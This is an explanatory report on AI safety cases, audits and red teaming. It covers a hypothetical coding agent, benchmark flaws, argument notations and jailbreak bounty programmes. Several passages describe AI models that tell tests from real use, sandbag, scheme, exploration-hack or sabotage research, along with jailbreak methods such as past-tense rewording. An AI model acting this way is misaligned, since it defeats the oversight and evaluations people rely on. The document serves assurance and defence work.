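# Safety cases and audit evidence: how to show that an AI system has been adequately tested

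## What does it mean to say that an AI system has been adequately tested?

Testing an AI system means running it under chosen conditions and recording what it does. The companies that build general-purpose AI models (programs that write text, produce software and increasingly operate computers on a user's behalf) test them before release, and the results inform decisions about who may use a model and what protections it needs. Customers, insurers and governments rely on the same results, usually without access to the details. Much of the vocabulary comes from older fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where operators argue that an aircraft or a plant is safe enough, and financial auditing, where outsiders examine a company's accounts. AI testing does not offer the confidence that those fields can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey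 of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. Computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

Suppose a firm that sells billing software wants a coding agent (a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands) to fix bugs in its product. The agent's developer has run it on 500 programming problems with automatic checks, and it passed all 500. This shows that this version of the agent, with the tools it had during the test, produced 500 changes that satisfied the checks. The agent probably also has some real programming skill, provided that the problems were hard and the answers were not in its training data. But the result doesn't show that the firm can safely use the agent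 on its billing code, because nobody has yet stated what the agent would have to do, or avoid doing, to be safe enough.

### Four things a testing claim must state

The claim that an AI system has been "adequately tested" can be true or false only once someone says what the testing must be adequate for. Anyone making the claim has to specify the system, including the model, its tools and its safeguards (measures that keep a capable system from causing harm, such as refusal training or a filter). They also have to specify the use, the harms considered, and the level of risk or degree of confidence that would be tolerable.

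The system is easy to misidentify, because the version tested often differs from the version sold. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model, the agent and the deployed system. The agent adds memory, tools and the software that runs the model in a loop, and the deployed system also includes other agents, the human operators and the organisation around them. The paper is about military systems, but the distinction also applies to billing. The developer may have tested the agent on an isolated machine with a blank memory, while the firm will connect it to its own code and let it keep notes from one week to the next. As the notes accumulate, the agent is no longer quite the one the developer tested, even if nobody has announced an update. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues,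 2026) calls judging the whole from one part in isolation an abstraction error. The remedy in *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, is to test the assembled system through the same route it will use to connect to other software.

How the system is used matters as much. An engineer who reads every change before it goes live loses a few minutes to a faulty one, but if the agent publishes its own changes at night, the same fault is in customers' invoices by morning. For a general-purpose model, the range of uses may be almost unlimited. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, expect the usual context to be widespread deployment, in which many people can use the system for open-ended purposes.

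Automatic checks on bug fixes test for only one kind of harm, broken code. They provide little evidence about whether the agent will delete a database, leak customer records, or obey an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a bug report. For some harms, such as cyberattacks, the 500 passes even count against the case for safety, because evidence that the agent is capable weakens an inability argument (an argument that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question).

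People most often leave out the tolerable level of risk. As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues set the threshold for unacceptable risk at a one-in-ten-million or higher yearly probability that a system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. It is hard to see what tests could support such a number for a current AI model. Published policies tend to be vaguer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's rules for managing catastrophic risk, recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic concedes there that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold. This leaves a great deal to whoever judges the argument, and Bengio and colleagues find no established mechanism for validating developers'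 decisions about acceptable risk before release.

A complete claim might be that version 3 of the billing agent will introduce an error that reaches customers' invoices in fewer than one change in a thousand, when it has write access to the billing code but not to live customer data and an engineer approves each change. This is specific enough for an outsider to dispute. They can also see that the 500 passes do little to support it, because they came from a different set-up with no reviewing engineer and are too few to establish so low a rate with the customary 95 per cent confidence. Even the rate may be the wrong target, since an average can hide a small set of intolerable errors, a danger that *AI-GRACE* also flags. A rounding mistake and a doubled bill for every customer would each count as one faulty change.

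### Whether the tests ran, what they measured and what they justify

Arguments about testing make no progress when the two sides are answering different questions. One question is whether the developer ran the tests, which someone can check from the logs, the dates and the version number. Another is whether the tests measured the right thing, which depends on their design. A third is whether the results justify the decision, which also depends on the stakes, the alternatives and everything else the decision-maker knows. A developer that truthfully says it ran every test on its list has answered only the first question.

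Something close to the invented case happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. OpenAI published it in 2024 after software engineers had screened 1,699 candidates. For each problem an AI model writes a repair, and hidden tests check whether the repair works. Developers across the industry reported their scores, so there was little doubt that they had run the tests. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using the set and explained its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Its reviewers had examined 138 problems that one of its models did not reliably solve, and found material faults in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 problems, a sixth of the whole set. Some tests rejected correct repairs for lacking a function name that the problem description never mentioned. OpenAI also found that every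 leading model it probed could reproduce official solutions or details of the problem text for some tasks, a sign that the models had seen them in training. One of its own models had solved 31 problems that reviewers thought almost impossible to solve from the description, so a perfect score on this set would be grounds for suspicion.

An accurate test score can also be a misleading measure of the quality of the work. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked software maintainers to review AI-written code changes to their projects. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that had passed the automatic tests, even after adjusting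 for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may well do better. METR also does not treat the result as a fundamental limit, since the agents, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. The result still matters to the billing firm, whose engineers will have to maintain the code.

Replacing a flawed test does not necessarily help. OpenAI at first recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's problems were broken. Some had tests that checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass. The faults in the two benchmarks therefore push scores both up and down, so lowering every score slightly would not correct for them.

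Even if the 500 problems were sound, the firm would still have to decide whether to use the system, and that decision depends on things no test measures. Richard and colleagues distinguish testing, which generates data, from evaluation, which judges the data against criteria, and from the determination to put a system into service. That determination weighs the evaluation together with need, cost and schedule, and is typically made under an authority outside the testing organisation. The billing firm might reasonably go ahead on thin evidence if an engineer reviews everything and mistakes are easy to reverse, or refuse on much better evidence if neither is true.

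Richard and colleagues argue that the main weakness is in the reasoning that connects evidence to claim. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, including that a system behaves repeatably and that evidence about it stays current. AI agents weaken all eight, so tests can satisfy every procedural requirement and still give no good reason to expect the same behaviour in the field.

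### The methods, the people and the documents

Much of the raw data comes from two kinds of evaluation. A capability evaluation measures what a system can do, such as repair code or help design a weapon. A safeguard evaluation measures how well the protections hold when someone tries to get past them. The 500 problems were a capability evaluation, while trying to make the billing agent run a forbidden command would be part of a safeguard evaluation.

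In red teaming, people or programs act as adversaries to find failures that nobody thought to put on a fixed list. Bengio and colleagues caution that finding no failures does not show that the risks are low, particularly when the red team had limited access or resources.

An audit is an independent examination of claims or practices against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. It exists so that outsiders can rely on statements they cannot check themselves. Bengio and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include reviews by a company's own staff. Assurance is justified confidence that a system has a stated property, such as being safe enough for a stated use. It lets people act on that property without repeating all the work behind it.

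A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough in a stated context. It sets out the reasoning from test results to decision, often as a diagram of claims and sub-claims, so that other people can challenge it. Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case concern outcomes. "We tested the agent with the best available techniques" describes a process, and a safety case would still have to explain why a system tested that way is safe enough. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, wrote in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that nobody yet knew how to write a full and correct safety case for the most capable models. They listed how to word the top-level claim among the open problems.

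The developer builds the system, runs most of the tests and normally writes the safety case. An evaluator, who may work inside or outside the company, measures the system. An auditor checks whether the developer's claims are true and whether its practices meet a standard, which can require access to confidential records. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be outsiders because a developer under pressure to release has a structural conflict of interest when it judges its own precautions. A regulator may set criteria or demand evidence, depending on local law. The user, here the billing firm, bears many of the consequences but tends to see the least evidence. The agent's developer may have built it on another company's model. In that case, Brundage and colleagues hold, an audit of the developer is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

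These people mostly know one another's work through documents. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. A system card describes a particular system's properties, risks and test results. Developers usually publish it when they release the system. A risk report is a developer's argument about how large the risks from its models are. Anthropic added risk reports to its policy in February 2026 to explain how capabilities, threats and protections fit together and what overall level of risk results. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

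None of these documents would settle the billing firm's question. A system card could confirm that the 500 tests took place. A risk report under Anthropic's policy would contain an argument about catastrophes, not about the invoices the firm is worried about. The firm would have to build the last part of the argument itself.

### Why AI is harder to test than a bridge or a brake

An engineer who tests a brake has a specification, which is that it must stop a car of a given weight, from a given speed, within a given distance. She can also rely on physics to cover a whole range of conditions with a few well-chosen trials, because a brake that stops the car from 120 kilometres an hour will, other things equal, stop it from 80. A bridge designer can likewise calculate the load the bridge should bear and add a margin.

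An AI system has no full specification to test against, because nobody can write down everything that "help the user with her code" should include and exclude. *AI Assurance* (2026), a paper on testing AI in businesses, contrasts this with conventional software, where a passing set of tests confirms that the program matches its specification. According to the paper, testing an AI system can only keep reducing risk, partly because the most dangerous failures raise no error message and look like right answers. This overstates what tests show about conventional software, which also fails in ways that its tests missed, but the two do differ in degree.

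The inputs are open-ended too, and they can't be ordered on a scale as speeds can. Bengio and colleagues describe how researchers got past a model's safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense. Testing the present-tense version a thousand times would not have revealed this weakness. Established methods never required a list of every possible behaviour, as Richard and colleagues point out, but they did require the possibilities to be bounded well enough for a sample to represent the whole. Testers cannot take that boundary for granted when an agent chooses its own sources and tools.

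No one writes the behaviour line by line, either. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and researchers often cannot trace why a given input produces a given output. A change made for one purpose can therefore alter other behaviour. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers retrained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models. The billing firm should want new evidence for each new version of its agent, even when the only change listed in the release notes is a friendlier tone.

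Unlike a bridge, some AI models can tell a test from real use and behave differently during the test, which may hide the capability that the testers are looking for.

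## What is a safety case and how is one built?

The billing firm has a test result and a decision to make, but it has no safety case, which is a written argument connecting the two. The AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* takes its definition from the British Ministry of Defence, under which a case must be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". A folder of test reports doesn't qualify because it contains no argument from the reports to a conclusion.

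### From reactors to self-driving cars

Britain's nuclear industry had the first formal safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates to 1965. The Nuclear Installations Act of that year required operators to hold a licence. *Safety Cases*, by the offshore safety official Wilkinson (2002), explains that a standard licence condition requires them to produce and maintain an adequate safety case. The present regulator, ONR, also requires them to review their cases periodically.

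Other industries followed after disasters. In 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people on the site, and an accident at Seveso in Italy two years later led to a European directive. From 1984 British manufacturers who handled dangerous substances had to assess their own sites in a written safety report. Offshore oil operators had no such requirement when the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in the North Sea in July 1988. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first was that regulation should require each operator to submit a safety case for each of its installations (quoted in Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*).

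When Sujan, Habli and colleagues reviewed safety cases in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (2016), civil aviation, defence, the railways and carmaking already used them, and makers of medical devices such as infusion pumps were becoming interested. Safety cases for self-driving cars then had to cover machine learning. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 for autonomous vehicles and similar products, calls for a safety case instead of a set list of road tests. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, covers only the machine-learning component. Developers who follow it build the safety argument alongside the component, from its safety requirements and training data to its verification and deployment.

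A regulator who wants safe machinery can prescribe the precautions or set a goal. Wilkinson contrasts two British rules from the 1960s. The Power Press Regulations of 1965 required an appointed person to inspect and test every safety device on a press after its tools were set and before anyone used it. The Factories Act of 1961 required only that every dangerous part of machinery be "securely fenced", and left factories to work out which parts were dangerous and how to fence them.

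A safety case regime requires more of the operator than either rule. The operator has to find the hazards in its plant, choose the controls, and persuade a regulator that they reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The regulator can reject the argument and stop the work. If the regulator accepts it, the operator must run the plant as it said it would, and commits an offence if it doesn't.

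Prescription can work very well. Many people credited the power press rules, and the inspectors who enforced them, with a dramatic fall in accidents, but a power press was a familiar machine. Sujan and colleagues report the criticism that prescriptive rules can hold back industries with fast-moving technology and let firms comply without understanding their own risks. AI is an extreme example of such technology. If a regulator had written a pass mark on SWE-bench Verified into law in 2024, by February 2026 it would have been enforcing a test that the test's own publisher had given up.

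The obvious drawback is that the party writing the argument has the most to gain from a favourable conclusion. Wilkinson therefore counts a competent, independent regulator with adequate legal powers among the essentials. If an AI company writes a safety case only because its own safety framework calls for one, there may be no such regulator to read it. The company might still learn something, since Wilkinson thinks the main benefit comes from preparing the case. He gives the example of an oil platform operator that, while preparing its case, discovered long stretches of pressure-relief pipe without emergency shutdown valves. The repairs cost some £6 million. That platform was built in the 1970s, but Feakins and colleagues stress that a case should ideally start with the design and continue until decommissioning. Most AI safety cases so far concern a finished model just before deployment.

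### Two ways to draw an argument

A safety case can be written in prose, but gaps in a long prose argument are easy to miss, so engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram. One notation for these diagrams, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), has three basic elements. A claim is a statement that is true or false. Evidence is a test result, a proof, an expert survey or anything else that establishes facts. An argument explains why some evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to support a larger claim.

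The billing firm could start with the claim that fewer than one change in a thousand will carry an error through to customers' invoices. An argument by *decomposition* breaks this into smaller claims: fewer than one in fifty of the agent's changes contain such an error, and the reviewing engineer misses no more than one in twenty of those that do. Multiplying the two rates gives one in a thousand. The argument also needs a side-claim that the smaller claims together establish the original one. Here, the side-claim is that no change reaches the invoices without review and that the engineer's miss rate was measured on this agent's mistakes. The second condition matters because an engineer who is good at spotting her colleagues' slips may do worse with errors that look like right answers.

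The firm still can't observe next year's changes, so it might use *substitution*, which replaces a claim with one that is easier to test. It could claim that the agent made errors in fewer than one in fifty repairs when the firm tried it on last year's bugs. The side-claim would be that next year's bugs will resemble last year's. The log of the trial is the evidence at the bottom of the safety case. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) includes an argument at this level too, called *evidence incorporation*, to explain why the evidence supports the claim.

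Their diagrams also include defeaters, which are specific reasons for doubt. In the billing case, one defeater would be that the engineer has to review eighty changes a day and stops reading carefully after the first dozen. The firm should either show that this doesn't happen or reduce the workload.

Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, covers the same ground with six elements.

| Element | What it holds | In the billing case |
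|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim that needs support | Fewer than one change in a thousand puts an error on an invoice |
| Strategy | The way a goal divides into smaller goals | Treat the agent's errors and the engineer's review separately |
| Solution | A reference to the evidence | The log of the trial on last year's bugs |
| Context | The conditions under which the goal applies | Version 3, with write access to the code but not to live customer data |
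| Assumption | A statement that the case takes as true without support | The mix of bugs will stay roughly the same |
| Justification | The reason for choosing a goal or strategy | Why one in a thousand is a tolerable rate |

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) connects the elements of a safety case with two kinds of link, one for support and one for context. It is common in high-risk industries. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) is simpler to read, but it may show an assumption as just another unsupported claim, whereas GSN has a separate symbol for assumptions. Neither notation fixes a bad argument. The AI Security Institute was unsure how much structure suits AI safety cases, because the crucial details will depend on scientific debate about experiments however the argument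 is laid out.

### One case, from the top claim to the test score

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK institute, sets out the structure of a safety case about cyberattacks. The case is an inability argument, so the developer has to show that the system could not do the harm even without safeguards. The paper is a template that a developer would fill in from the top, and it contains no real test results.

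The top claim of a safety case is that the system poses no unacceptable risk. Goemans and colleagues put no number on "unacceptable", because a numerical threshold would imply more rigour than test results can yet support. They leave it to others to weigh the benefits and decide what is acceptable. The top claim divides into one claim for each kind of danger, such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. A side-claim is that this list of dangers is complete and that several acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one.

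The cyber claim then splits into two claims, one about conventional attacks, which use techniques experts already understand and observe, and one about novel attacks, which would use AI for methods nobody yet knows. Every attack is one or the other, so the split needs no evidence.

**Risk models.** For conventional attacks, the developer describes the possible attackers, their actions and their targets. Goemans and colleagues follow one such risk model down the diagram. In it, the system helps a "technical non-expert" find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. This person might be a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The claim is that the system cannot raise the analyst to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience.

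There are too many combinations of attacker, method and target to test them all. Under the template, developers should evaluate at least the easiest ones, on the assumption that a system that cannot help with a simple attack is unlikely to help with a sophisticated one. Developers should support this assumption with evidence, because language models' abilities progress from easy to hard less consistently than people's do.

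**Proxy tasks.** Testing an AI system on a real power station would be too dangerous, so the developer uses capture-the-flag exercises instead, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. One set covers finding weaknesses and another covers exploiting them.

The scores mean little without human scores to compare them with. Ideally, the developer has non-experts and apprentices attempt the same exercises using only internet search. If non-experts score 10 and apprentices score 40, for example, the relevant pass mark lies somewhere between the two. But volunteers may not try as hard as criminals would, which the paper lists among the reasons such experiments are hard to trust. It also notes that commercial pressure gives developers an incentive to choose tasks on which their system does badly, so an outsider should check the choice.

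**Test settings.** The system can attempt the exercises alone, with hints from a human overseer, or as an assistant to people whose performance the developer compares with that of unaided people. The third setting is closest to the worry about the data analyst, but it is slow and expensive. It can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent around the model, and that agent might achieve more than the attacker would by chatting with the model.

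The lowest-level claim in the safety case is that the system scored below the apprentice mark on this set of exercises in this setting. Anyone can check that claim against a log, and an independent review should confirm that the test was run correctly. The developer must also show that the low score reflects low ability. The score could instead be low because the testers didn't try hard enough to bring out what the system can do, or because the system deliberately underperformed (sandbagging).

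How hard testers should try to draw out a model's abilities depends on the attacker. For the data analyst, modest effort with prompts and ordinary tools may be enough. For a hostile state, the template calls for the best known methods, including fine-tuning, which is further training on worked examples of the task. Even then, the state may have a private collection of software vulnerabilities to train on, which the testers don't have. Goemans and colleagues therefore set the pass marks low enough to leave a margin for this difference.

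The 2024 template said it was very unlikely that the models of the day could sandbag, and that no language model had yet led to a novel kind of cyberattack. A developer filling it in now would have to make a new argument for both points.

The test score is a small part of the case. It supports the top claim only if the developer has listed the right dangers and risk models, chosen tasks that resemble real attacks, set the right pass mark and elicited the system's full ability. Some side-claims about completeness have no supporting evidence, and the template marks them as assumptions. Goemans and colleagues call this kind of uncertainty perhaps the core challenge for such cases.

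### A claim with no argument under it

The branch about novel attacks has a different problem. Its claim, as Feakins and colleagues quote it, is "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". Three pieces of evidence appear directly below the claim, with no argument in between. The first shows that the developer monitors the system, its uses and the wider threat landscape. The second is a written procedure for revising the safety case if monitoring finds something new. The third is an emergency procedure for taking the system offline.

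All three could be sound and the claim could still be false, because they describe what the developer would do after a novel attack appeared, and the claim is that there's no risk of one.

The missing argument would have to be roughly that the developer will notice any novel attack, act on what it notices, and withdraw the system before the harm becomes unacceptable. For this to hold, the time to notice plus the time to withdraw must be shorter than the time the attack needs to do serious damage. If monitoring takes three days to raise the alarm, the argument fails for any attack that does serious damage within an afternoon. Goemans and colleagues list as defeaters that harm may occur before monitoring detects it and that developers have strong incentives not to shut down a product. But without the written argument, a reader can't see which step these defeaters would undermine.

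The repaired claim is also weaker than the original because it relies on the developer to contain a novel attack. That makes it a claim about safeguards, and an inability argument is supposed to hold without any. It fails for a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

Feakins and colleagues mention the flaw only briefly, as part of a longer criticism that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. The flaw is easy to fix on paper. The 2025 debate sketch, which shares three authors with the template, requires an argument linking every claim to its evidence.

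In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a common vocabulary for developers, because one team's "robustness claim" may mean something different from another's. They divide claims into those based on assertions, constraints and capabilities. Arguments can be demonstrative, comparative, causal or explanatory, risk-based, or normative. Evidence falls into seven families: empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, operational, model-based, and the products of formal methods, such as proofs. The categories overlap on purpose, so a single piece of reasoning may belong to several.

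The billing firm will probably want to use the comparative argument. It could claim that the agent makes no more invoice errors than its engineers do now. Lee and colleagues note that AI developers often compare their systems with people or older software that nobody ever certified. If the firm never measured its engineers' error rate, it has no baseline for the comparison. A reviewer can use the taxonomy to identify the kind of argument and decide what to ask about it, but not to judge whether the argument is good. Lee and colleagues accept that classification alone doesn't show how to assemble a working case, and they add reusable templates, illustrated with an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government.

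### Why wouldn't the system cause a catastrophe?

An older and simpler classification, from *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), has had more influence on AI safety cases. It sorts arguments by their reason for expecting no catastrophe, and illustrates them with a diamond that a robber might steal. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), because he is in jail (control), because he does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security service says it is secure (deference).

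An *inability* argument needs the kind of evidence the cyber template lays out. Clymer and colleagues add that the system must remain incapable for as long as people use it, even if users connect it to new software or train it further. The red team that devised the dangerous strategies must also have been nearly as inventive as real attackers. Since no red team will think of everything, Clymer and colleagues want a margin of safety. A system that fails even at much easier versions of the dangerous task is more reassuring than one that narrowly fails at the task itself.

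An inability argument can be very strong for a weak system. It weakens as models improve, because developers are working to create many of the skills that a system must lack for the argument to hold. An agent that can find and repair a flaw in the firm's billing code has much of what it needs to find and exploit a flaw in someone else's. Clymer and colleagues expect that any system able to automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would also have some of the dangerous capabilities. Better tests don't help, since they will only show more clearly that a capable system is capable. When Buhl and colleagues outlined an inability case in 2024, they did not claim that it would be sufficient even for near-term systems.

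A *control* argument is that although a system could do harm if unrestricted, measures such as monitoring will prevent it. A red team has tested these measures by trying to defeat them.

In a *trustworthiness* argument, the developer accepts that the system could cause a catastrophe but claims that it won't, because it reliably behaves as intended. The developer needs dependable evaluations in a wide variety of circumstances and a reason to expect the same behaviour after release. Rare inputs make this hard. If one request in a hundred million triggers disastrous behaviour, a tester who tries a million requests has about a one per cent chance of finding one, while a service that handles a billion a day will receive about ten daily. A system might also behave well in tests because it is waiting for a better opportunity to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues suggested that developers could try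 to rule this out, or could look inside the model for signs that it represents its own actions as harmful, but thought that either approach would probably require fundamental advances in research.

*Deference* means relying on an AI adviser's judgement that another system is safe. The evidence must show that the adviser judges at least as reliably as human decision-makers do, and that it reports its judgements honestly. Clymer and colleagues thought the systems of early 2024 fell far short. AI judgement has improved since then, but that meets only the first requirement. The second needs a trustworthiness argument about the adviser, so a developer without one can't rely on deference.

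They expected developers to move through these arguments in roughly this order as systems became more powerful. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) makes the same prediction about the danger that a system manipulates the people around it. Arguments from inability and control both require the system's capabilities to stay below some threshold. Once a system has passed it, developers are left with arguments from trustworthiness.

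### What a case for a capable model still assumes

Two attempts to write down such cases show how much would have to be taken on trust. One is by Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, most of them at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. By scheming they mean that a system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They break the risk into three factors:

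P(catastrophe through scheming) = P(the system can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(catastrophe, if it does)

"Catastrophe" here means any outcome the developer has declared unacceptable. A developer can try to show that any of the factors is close to zero, by arguing that the system can't scheme, that it wouldn't, or that it would do no serious harm if it did. Balesni and colleagues use the formula to organise the reasoning and warn that actual numbers would very likely be badly calibrated. They thought the science behind arguments that a system wouldn't scheme was too immature to be the main basis of a safety case, so they used those arguments only as support.

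The argument that the system can't scheme resembles the cyber template and relies on the same assumptions. The list of relevant capabilities must be complete, and there is no agreed procedure for showing that it is. Tests must cover every item on the list and predict behaviour in real use. The system must also have shown its full ability during testing, which is hard to assume if it is suspected of scheming, because it might hide what it can do.

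A developer could argue that the system is incapable of sandbagging. Balesni and colleagues note that this argument doesn't help when the test measures the very capabilities that sandbagging requires, because a sandbagging system would fail that test too. Fine-tuning on examples of excellent work may bring out hidden ability, but only if the examples suit the system. Balesni and colleagues imagine a model that solves physics problems best by running simulations. If all the examples show exact derivations on paper, the training will steer the model away from its better method, and its score will understate what it can do.

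The paper's worked example uses hypothetical test results. Part of the example relies on probes of the model's internal activity, and the paper acknowledges in a footnote that nobody had yet validated probes in the way described. It concludes that there is no scientific consensus on what evidence would validate the assumptions.

The debate sketch addresses a question that Balesni and colleagues set aside: how to argue that a capable system won't misbehave. Its example is an imagined agent that does AI research inside a company, working in a sealed datacentre for about twelve hours at a time and sending back something like a research paper. The fear is that the agent will sabotage the research with false results. To make it honest, the developer trains it through debate. Two copies of the model argue about a question, a judge decides which was right, and the training rewards the copies based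 on that decision. If the rules are good, a copy should do worse by lying.

The case rests on four claims. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases. That fraction stays below a limit, ε, during use because training never stops. With so few errors, the agent cannot do unacceptable damage.

The last claim depends on a calculation. An agent that takes *n* actions makes about ε × *n* errors, and this must be well below *Z*, the number of bad actions that successful sabotage would take. Suppose that ε is one in a thousand, a run has 2,000 actions, and sabotage takes twenty bad ones. The agent would make about two errors per run, far fewer than sabotage would take. But if it could carry a plan over from one run to the next, it could reach twenty in about ten runs. The developer therefore wipes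 the datacentre between runs, and the case assumes that the agent can't interfere with the wiping or coordinate with later runs in some other way.

The claim about training is much less secure. A model might avoid trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. To rule this out, the case needs what Buhl and colleagues call an exploration guarantee, and they say they do not know how to obtain a robust one. They also assume that exploration hacking is the main thing that could go wrong at this point, but they describe this assumption as mostly a hunch and leave the evidence box blank.

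People also can't directly check that debating well leads to true answers, because the method is meant for questions that humans can't reliably judge. The sketch instead compares the debate with an imaginary one in which the debaters make every possible argument and counterargument and a simulated human judge rules on each line. This exhaustive debate would be impractical to run. The developer has to show that the short debate reaches nearly the same result and that the exhaustive one would usually reach the truth. This also requires that small changes in the probabilities along the way do not alter the outcome. The evidence box is blank here too.

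Buhl and colleagues say that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". They wrote it mainly to find out which evidence is missing, and for that purpose leaving a box blank is more useful than filling it in vaguely. Some of the evidence they do list is still hard to supply. For example, they support the claim that every important way the imaginary debate could go wrong has been found with evidence that enough red teaming has taken place, but they don't specify how much would be enough.

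## What does red teaming prove?

Suppose the billing firm pays two security specialists to spend a week trying to make its agent run a forbidden command. If they succeed and can repeat it while someone watches, the firm knows that its safeguards have a hole. If they fail, the firm knows only that these two people didn't find a hole in a week with the access they had, and another specialist still might.

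*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) concludes that no experiment can prove a defence robust. At most, evaluators can try hard to break the defence and fail.

Someone still has to check that a seemingly successful attack really produced harmful output. Red teams produce far more output than experts can read, so they often leave this decision to an automatic grader. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six graders with human judgements on two sets of examples and found that the choice of grader changes the measured success rate. Even a confirmed attack doesn't show how many ordinary attackers would find the same weakness, or how much damage they could do with it.

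### Who attacks, and what they should write down

Domain experts, such as virologists or professional hackers, can recognise a dangerous answer and may work on one problem for months. In a bounty programme, a company pays outsiders for the flaws they report, which gives them an incentive to find some. A public competition is open to almost anyone and brings in ideas that a small team wouldn't have had. Automated attackers are programs, often language models themselves, that make huge numbers of attempts. *GPT-5.6*, OpenAI's system card for a model from July 2026, reports that the company used over 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is one method that defeats a model's safeguards across a whole class of harmful requests.

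The choice of attackers affects which flaws red teaming finds. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six early exercises, most run by AI companies. Crowdsourced attackers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task and concentrated on risks where they could succeed easily, so harder ones may have gone untested. Two of the six exercises ran for six or seven months before the model's release.

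Anyone relying on a red team's result needs a record of what the team did. Feffer and colleagues propose a long list of questions that this record should answer. The table applies the main ones to a bounty programme for a prototype safeguard. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the programme in unusual detail.

| Item | Anthropic's bounty programme |
|---|---|
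| System | Prototype filters guarding the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Attackers | 405 people invited from 800 applicants, of whom about 183 were active |
| Effort | About 4,720 hours over two months (90 per cent interval: 3,242 to 7,417) |
| Access | The guarded model, a description of its architecture and, for most of the programme, one retry after feedback |
| Scope | Ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
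| Success criterion | Answers to all ten, each with at least half the detail that an unrestricted model gives |
| Attempts | 113 submitted reports |
| Fixes | A later version with far fewer needless refusals, which these attackers did not target |

The interval for the hours is wide because Sharma and colleagues estimated them from usage logs, then calibrated the estimate against the time participants reported. They warn that this may have inflated the total. Feffer and colleagues found much less information about the older exercises. No company disclosed the full cost, and only half of the exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour.

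### A clean result that lasted five days

The filters in Anthropic's programme are separate AI models trained on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. One checks what the user types and another checks the answer as it appears, and either can stop the exchange. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak and paid out $95,000 in all.

Nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions. Nine reports got past the filters on more than six questions when an answer needed only half the detail an unrestricted model gives. When Sharma and colleagues required the full detail, no report succeeded on more than five. The questions also varied widely in difficulty, with four reports succeeding on the hardest and more than thirty on the easiest. The same filters would have looked stronger if the organisers had chosen ten hard questions.

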